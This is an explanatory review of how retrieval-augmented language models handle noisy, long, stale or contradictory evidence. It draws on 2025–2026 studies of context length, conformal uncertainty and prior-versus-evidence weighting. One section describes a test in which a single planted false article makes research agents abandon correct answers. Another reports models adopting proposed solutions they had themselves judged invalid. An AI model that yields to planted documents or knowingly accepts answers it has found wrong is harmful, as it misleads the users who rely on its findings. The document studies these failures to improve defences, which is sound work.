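In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's uncertainty by counting the answers that remain plausible. They turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and applied conformal prediction, the method behind the guaranteed filter described earlier. On one set of questions, they found a probability threshold that the right option reaches 90% of the time. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option that reaches this threshold. If the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives 5 p.m. a probability of 0.60, 6 p.m. 0.30, 7 p.m. 0.07 and 8 p.m. 0.03, the set contains 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., so its size is two. They reported uncertainty as the average set size under this rule and a similar one.

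Unlike token entropy, set size depends on which answers are correct. A model that is often confident and wrong gives many correct options a tiny probability, which lowers the threshold for including an option and enlarges the sets. A large set can therefore mean either that the model is uncertain or that it is often confidently wrong.

The main generator was Llama-3.1-8B. Fusion searches with several rewordings of the question and merges the results. HyDE has the model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for similar texts. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the set size.

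| Task and method | No retrieval | 10 passages | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics, Fusion | 34 / 3.48 | 37 / 3.36 | 36 / 3.57 | 36 / 3.59 | 35 / 3.53 |
| Olympiad mathematics, HyDE | 34 / 3.48 | 40 / 3.69 | 36 / 3.57 | 31 / 3.71 | 24 / 3.83 |
| Descriptions of code changes, Fusion | 21 / 4.64 | 82 / 2.19 | 74 / 2.16 | 71 / 2.24 | 68 / 2.48 |
| Descriptions of code changes, HyDE | 21 / 4.64 | 73 / 2.38 | 82 / 2.24 | 73 / 2.18 | 73 / 2.16 |
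| General facts (CRAG), Fusion | 55 / 2.61 | 66 / 2.38 | 68 / 2.29 | 68 / 2.29 | 68 / 2.29 |
| General facts (CRAG), HyDE | 55 / 2.61 | 62 / 2.42 | 65 / 2.36 | 64 / 2.44 | 65 / 2.40 |
| Python code, Fusion | 88 / 1.66 | 86 / 1.73 | 85 / 1.68 | 85 / 1.70 | 84 / 1.71 |
| Python code, HyDE | 88 / 1.66 | 85 / 1.68 | 82 / 1.70 | 84 / 1.73 | 84 / 1.71 |

The clearest harm was with HyDE in mathematics. With 500 passages, the model scored 24%, about the same as guessing among four options and well below its score without retrieval. On Python code, the model already did well without retrieval, and the number of passages hardly mattered.

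Fusion's results on general facts are identical from 50 passages to 500, probably because it cuts off the retrieved text at 4,000 tokens. The Fusion rows therefore show the effect of a longer candidate list under a fixed budget, not the effect of a larger budget. On code changes, Fusion's score fell 14 points as the list grew. That test had only 82 questions, so the drop is 11 or 12 answers and could partly be chance.

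A third method, FiD, uses a smaller T5 model. Its accuracy never changed by more than 2 points, but it was only between 21% and 31% with ten passages, so it had little room to fall.

Nguyen and colleagues also added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones. Most methods became less accurate and less certain on code changes and on checking claims from conversations. The irrelevant documents had little effect on the results for Python code.

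### Long prompts in 2025 and 2026

*Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one test, the prompt contained a target sentence about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The distractors were similar sentences, such as ones about advice from a professor or advice the narrator no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the prompt. Claude models tended to abstain when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The test used only one target sentence and four distractors per topic, so the size of the effect may depend on those sentences.

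The team also tested the models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with only the roughly 300 relevant tokens than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The longer prompt added distractors and required the model to find the evidence, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

Newer models find a single fact in a long prompt more reliably. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered every question that needed one piece of evidence at lengths up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). At that length, GPT-5 scored 94% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 81%. Even the strong models lost more accuracy when they had to combine several pieces.

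Other tests from 2026 also suggest that the difficulty of the task matters a great deal:

- *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about networks of connected items. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38% to 44% at lengths from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which was not statistically significant. Changing the type of distracting text, for example from essays to code, had no clear effect, but such text may contain few competing answers.
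- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on prompts of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but all fell sharply as the tasks became harder.
- *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave AI agents tasks with growing amounts of context. Leading commercial and open models performed similarly at 8,000 tokens. A gap opened at around 32,000, and in longer settings the commercial models were two to three times as accurate.

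A stronger model therefore helps most when the prompt is long. Size isn't the only factor, though, since the number of documents didn't affect even the small Qwen2 model in the MuSiQue experiment.

### One false document

Unlike those tests, *DRNOISE* (2026) focuses on contradictions. It has 100 research tasks for AI agents that search a collection of documents. In one task, the agent must find which supplier held a safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document names the supplier, but the agent can work it out from either of two sets of records. The researchers then added one short article that named the wrong supplier.

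| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

Most of GPT-5.4's errors seem to come from how it searched. With the false document in the collection, it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete set of records for 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. A larger budget can therefore help a great deal if the prompt contains the right records.

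The test favours the false document because it is the only one that states an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the score from 12 to only 28. More specific instructions to distinguish summaries from records raised it to between 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what kind of false document to expect.

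Stale knowledge also remains a problem. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and six open-model configurations on 225 facts that changed after the models' training, such as the name of PayPal's chief executive. Given the same search results, the models gave an outdated answer 6.4% of the time when they opened no page and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened.

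Harder questions might explain part of that difference, so the team also put the relevant page in the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Gemma-4-31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was supplied. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16. Showing only snippets saves tokens but can reduce accuracy. The two larger models made much better use of the full page than Qwen3-8B did.

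### How evidence combines with a model's prior

Findings differ on whether stronger models handle conflicts better. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence. However, Qwen3-14B resisted outdated statements much better than the smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis looked for a general rule by running more than ten million trials on twelve open models with about 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model solved problems alone, judged proposed answers, and solved the problems again with a proposed answer in the prompt. The evidence was a single answer from a tool or a user, not a retrieved passage.

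Their formula for the final probability of an answer y is

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

Here q(y) is the prior probability and w is the weight the model gives to its prior. The tilt φ(y) is the strength of the evidence for the answer it supports, and it is zero for all other answers. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one. A model that follows Bayes' rule has a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, all nine models tested had a w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their priors too little weight.

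Suppose a model's prior probabilities for the Hartwell library's closing time are 0.50 for 5 p.m. (correct), 0.45 for 6 p.m. (outdated) and 0.05 for 8 p.m. Let w be 0.5 and the tilt be 2. If a passage gives the time as 6 p.m., the values before rescaling are √0.50 = 0.71, √0.45 × e² = 4.96 and √0.05 = 0.22. Dividing each by their sum, 5.89, gives the first row of the table.

| Time in the passage | Probability of 5 p.m. | Probability of 6 p.m. | Probability of 8 p.m. | Entropy (0.86 nats before) |
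|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. (outdated) | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 8 p.m. (wrong) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 p.m. (correct) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Evidence of the same strength raises the model's confidence in 6 p.m., an answer it initially gave about even odds, to 84%, but raises its confidence in the implausible 8 p.m. to only 55%. Some difference is rational, since a model that gave its prior full weight (w = 1) would reach 86% and 28%. Underweighting the prior therefore mainly makes the model too easy to persuade of implausible answers.

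The outdated passage also lowers entropy almost as much as the correct one, so a filter such as Information Gain Pruning could not easily distinguish them.

Kawada and Kellis tested whether models more readily accept wrong answers they already tend to give. They sampled each model's answers to an arithmetic problem, then proposed its most frequent wrong answer back to it. Gemma-4-31B adopted this answer 65.4% of the time, but adopted other wrong answers about as far from the truth only 6.4% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their most frequent wrong answers 99% of the time and the other wrong answers 63% to 66% of the time. If this carries over to retrieval, a model is especially likely to accept an outdated page when it learned the same outdated fact in training.

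In arithmetic, larger models in the same family generally gave more weight to their priors, with a weight of 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.38 for Qwen3-32B, for example. A higher weight helps a model resist implausible falsehoods but also makes it harder to correct. The weight also varied by task, and for Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.64 in arithmetic but only 0.17 on logic puzzles.

The formula is an approximation. In the arithmetic tests, only 31% to 60% of the total tilt fell on the proposed answer, and the rest spread to other answers.

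### When the same evidence helps or harms

The paper's summary describes evidence as helping weaker models and harming stronger ones. But the main experiment compares easy and hard questions for the same model, so "stronger" here means better at a particular question. The evidence was a wrong answer close to the right one. On questions the models almost never solved without it, it raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it narrowed the range of plausible answers. On questions they usually solved, it lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%.

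Whether to consult a source therefore depends on the model's own accuracy as well as the source's. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, R its accuracy when the source is right, and W its accuracy when the source is wrong. Consulting the source helps if the source is right more often than

(G − W) / (R − W)

For the easier questions, G is 0.763 and W is 0.224. If we assume R is 0.95, the source has to be right more than 74% of the time to help. For the hard questions, G is below W, so the threshold is negative and even a source that always gives near misses would help.

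This supports retrieving less when a model is likely to be right already, but not giving up retrieval. With a source that is right 80% of the time, all nine models did better when they always consulted it than when they never did. Compared with the ideal rule, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points.

### Recognising an error and using it anyway

A stronger model may be better at spotting a false answer, but this helps only if the model acts on what it notices. The clearest test used logic puzzles in which a model must assign true or false to each of several variables so that every condition holds. In these puzzles, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one.

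Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions when asked to check them and allowed to show their working. When the same solutions appeared as proposed answers to the puzzle, each of the twelve adopted 93% to 100% of the ones it had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, adopted them all.

The rejection rates overstate the models' ability to check solutions, because every solution in this test was invalid and a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. In a fairer test, eleven models answered questions about individual conditions and scored between 67% and 100%. Guessing would give 50%, so most could detect at least some errors.

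The models also did little checking while solving the problems. In a later set of physics and biology tasks, ten of the twelve models used a median of at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens allowed for working. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted 45% of wrong answers in the third of cases with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. Longer reasoning may therefore reduce the problem, although a question's difficulty could also affect how much working the model does.

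### Exact repeats count for little, but not always nothing

Kawada and Kellis also gave models up to eight copies of the same wrong tool result. One copy shifted Llama-3.1-8B's log-odds towards the wrong answer by 15.5 nats, two copies by 16.5 and eight by 14.9. In the other models, too, the extra copies added much less than the first. The clearest increase was in the small Gemma-4-E4B, where the shift grew from 22.6 nats with one copy to 28.6 with eight.

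Repetition had a much larger effect in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, but their models chose between two equally plausible values. An extra nat of log-odds is small compared with 15.5, but it changes an even split to 73% against 27%. The two results may therefore be compatible, although the tasks and formats also differed.

### Which methods have been tested on stronger models?

The filters based on the generator's entropy have mostly been tested on small models, but many of the other methods have not.

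| Method | Generators or judges tested |
|---|---|
| Information Gain Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B, smaller Qwen models and several Llama models |
| LODESTAR, which adds a warning to each passage | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B |
| TruthfulRAG | Models including Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini |
| One report per copy chain | Llama 3.2 (3B), phi4 (14B), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| MMR, in the test of when to use it | Qwen3.8-27B |
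| CURATOR | A model with 120 billion parameters |
| SEAL-RAG | Models including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| AdaGATE | GPT-4o-mini |
| Newest-fact rule | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
| MADAM-RAG | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o-mini |
| EG-RAG | Models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 |

The evidence of the underlying problem is more recent than that for most of these remedies, as it includes errors by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how the reports were related.

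The formula for combining evidence with a prior has been tested only on open models, partly because measuring w requires detailed token probabilities. The URAG results on the number of passages come from small models, so they are weak evidence of how a leading 2026 model would handle 500 passages.
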